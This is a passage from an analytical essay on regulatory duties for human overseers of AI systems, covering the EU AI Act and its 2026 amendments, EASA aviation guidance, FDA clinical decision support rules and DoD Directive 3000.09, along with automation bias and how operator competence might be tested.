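- stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Understanding a system's limitations means knowing where it fails, which onboarding tries to teach. Interpreting an output is closer to knowing why the model gave it. Automation bias is a human tendency, so an overseer can understand it without understanding the model. Skitka's experiment with students showed that knowing about the bias may not be enough to prevent it. The last two items concern control. Polish employment advisers found that formal authority to override a system is worth little if managers discourage overrides.

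The Act requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider must enable understanding but does not have to ensure it. A provider can comply even if no overseer at the hospital learns the tool's weaknesses, as long as the design and documents made that possible.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two competent and trained people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. People who check separately are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, although a blurred photo could mislead both. A second crew member didn't reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but those crews worked together. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where requiring two checks is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not protect people in some of the cases where a false match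 would do the most harm.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the hospital's obligations as a deployer. Deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Requiring more than knowledge is sensible, because a trained clinician with no time or authority can't do much about a wrong output. But the article doesn't specify how much competence is necessary.

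### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 but postponed them. They will apply to the uses listed in the annex from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU's reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

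A system already on the market when these duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and this exemption also covers new units of the same model. A vendor that first sells a CT tool in June 2028 could keep selling that version for years without meeting Article 14. Most vendors will want to update their models, so how long they stay exempt depends largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

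The Commission can also limit Articles 13 and 14 for some products, such as medical devices, if the safety law for those products already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where this applies. It can't limit Article 26, so the hospital would still need trained overseers.

Article 4, on AI literacy, changed the most. It applies to AI systems in general and used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but the law explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any individual's level. The European Union still calls AI literacy a strategic priority but argues that the old duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on small firms.

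Article 4 is the least demanding of these four articles and the only one that currently binds a hospital. The hospital could probably comply by giving staff a text like the one the Estonian students read, even if it worked no better than it did for the students.

The Omnibus also creates a duty to share information about failures, but only between companies. If another company takes over as provider of a system, for example after modifying it, the original provider may have to tell it about known limitations and failure modes. Operators need this information more than any other, and the new provider will need it to comply with Article 14. But whether the clinician receives it depends on how the new provider writes its instructions.

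### Explanations for pilots and for engineers

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to aviation indirectly. Under the Omnibus, several kinds of aviation rules must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as technical guidance on trustworthy AI, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

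EASA separates operational explainability, which is for end users such as pilots, from development explainability, which is for the people who build the system. End users usually don't want details of a model's internals, according to Electronics Era's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems*. The pilots Zhang interviewed had similar priorities. Suppose a system that estimates landing distance is inaccurate on wet runways. An engineer needs to know what in the training data caused this, while a pilot needs to know before landing that the estimate is doubtful.

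In a 2026 paper, EASA writes that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It says users, organisations and authorities need information about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. EASA also asks for a clear and workable human role, which includes training, alerts, the ability to override the system and a way to recover from failures. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

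Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, notes in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA's work on AI also covers flight crew training. Slides from November 2025 show that EASA decided to move overreliance into its material on human factors. This is reasonable because overreliance depends on workload and displays as well as on what pilots have learned. But NPA 2025-07 was a consultation document, so it didn't oblige any airline to train its pilots differently.

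### Can the clinician review the basis for a recommendation?

In the United States, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The condition most relevant here, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them for a decision about a patient.

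The CT tool can't qualify, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. Software that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's record might qualify. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that if the software fails the test, the vendor can still sell it, but the FDA will regulate it as a device. So the test doesn't ban black boxes. It also doesn't require clinicians to review anything, since it concerns what the vendor intends the software to let them do.

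According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA advises explaining the basis for a recommendation by stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This mostly helps a clinician understand how the model works in general. An article in the National Law Review also lists relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown. For the antibiotic, this could be the patient's allergies, her kidney function and a laboratory result that hasn't arrived yet.

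With that information, the clinician can check the recommendation without knowing how the model weighed each fact. This is close to what Fok and Weld call verification, and the experiments suggest it is more useful than a list of feature weights. The FDA also considers whether the clinician has time to check. Under the 2026 guidance, it takes into account the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation, according to another article in the National Law Review. A display that passes the test in an outpatient clinic might therefore fail it in an emergency department. Another passage in the guidance still seems to exclude software for time-critical decisions altogether, which the article suggests may be an oversight.

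In the maze experiments, people rarely used an explanation that took too much effort to check, which supports considering how much time clinicians have. But even a clinician with plenty of time may accept the recommendation without looking at the evidence, and the test doesn't measure how often this happens.

### What must weapon operators know?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is more specific about training. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further input once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires both to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force.

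The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities and in the doctrine and procedures for using it. The services must also review this training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy functions and what its limitations are, including under realistic conditions and possible enemy actions.

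The directive's transparency rules require less of operators. Technologies and data sources must be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel", who could be engineers. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive's example is a display that shows which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take itself. Such a display might have helped the Patriot officer who didn't realise that ready launchers would fire, but it wouldn't have shown him why the system had classified a false track as a missile.

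Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. This is a stronger requirement than a training certificate, but it has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are equipment such as missiles. These exceptions seem to cover much of what Patriot and AEGIS do. The services must still certify the operators of these systems as trained.

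The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and specifies that this doesn't mean never engaging targets.

### Testing operators or counting attendance

Some of these duties concern what operators can do, so a regulator could check compliance by testing whether operators can tell right outputs from wrong ones. The other duties concern only what operators have been taught.

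| Duty | Understanding it asks for | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Why the model gave this output, and partly how it works | Test whether people use right and wrong outputs appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 14: limitations | Where the model fails | Test on real errors from its weak spots |
| AI Act, Article 14: automation bias | A human tendency, not the model | Quiz or attendance record |
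| AI Act, Article 26 | Not specified | Test for competence; certificate for training |
| AI Act, Article 4 | How AI works in general | Attendance record |
| EASA, operational explainability | Why the model gave this output, and its limits | Test in a flight simulator |
| FDA, independent review | The evidence for this output | Inspect the software, or test it on clinicians with some wrong recommendations |
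| Directive 3000.09, certified training | How the system works and where it fails | Certificate, unless the service adds a test |
| Directive 3000.09, demonstration before fielding | The same, in use | Exercise with some wrong classifications |

Testing operators on wrong outputs would be a poor check of the duty on automation bias, because someone can know that people tend to follow wrong outputs and still follow one. Article 4 is even harder to test through performance, since the Omnibus removed any need for staff to reach a particular level.

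The AI Act and Directive 3000.09 neither require nor prevent testing operators on wrong outputs. Such a test would also have to include correct outputs, or someone who rejected everything would pass. It would also need many errors. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a clinician catches at least 80% of the tool's errors. If the test allows no mistakes, she has to catch 14 out of 14. But a clinician who really catches 90% of errors would do this only 23% of the time, so most clinicians that good would fail. Testing a course or a display on a large group of clinicians would be more practical than licensing each of them this way.

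### Do these duties ask for the impossible?

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise, because people trust them more and then notice fewer failures. The post is right that a better model won't make the oversight duty in Article 14 easier to fulfil. It also claims that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. Article 14 does explicitly mention automation bias, but it only requires that people stay aware of it, and awareness didn't measurably help the aircrews in Mosier's study.

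The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. In *Navigating the Runway*, Halldale quotes its position that black-box systems are unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association also rejects the idea that people need to understand or control a system less because it is labelled AI. This position would keep airlines from using some models that are more accurate than any people can follow, and pilots would sometimes be less safe without them.

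The complaint about Directive 3000.09 is the opposite, that it is too vague to demand much. The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 version, like the original, doesn't clarify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" are. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the earlier version, notes that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people assume it does. Without a definition, it's hard to say when training has failed to meet the standard.

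Whether the AI Act requires the impossible depends on what "interpret" and "understand" mean. No course will enable a clinician to trace how a large neural network produced a score of 0.83, but she can learn that the score is less reliable on scans from an old machine, if the vendor has tested this and tells her. Under any definition, there are some errors that operators can't detect. For example, if two loan applicants have identical records but only one will repay, a model that gives both the same prediction will be wrong about one of them, and the operator can't tell which from the records.

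Regulators still have reasons to keep these duties. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, especially those that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. An overseer who catches only a third of the remaining errors is still useful, provided that nobody has relaxed the other safeguards because they assumed she would catch them all. Directive 3000.09 likewise combines training with testing of the weapon. EASA accepts that having a human in the loop isn't enough, but it keeps the human and asks for a workable role.

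Another reason is that personnel remain responsible for the use of AI under the Department of Defense's AI principles, which the directive incorporates. This gives commanders and operators a reason to take care, but it can also leave an operator with the blame for an error she had no realistic chance of catching. An employer that wants to hold her responsible should at least be able to show that people with the same training, display and time usually catch that kind of error.
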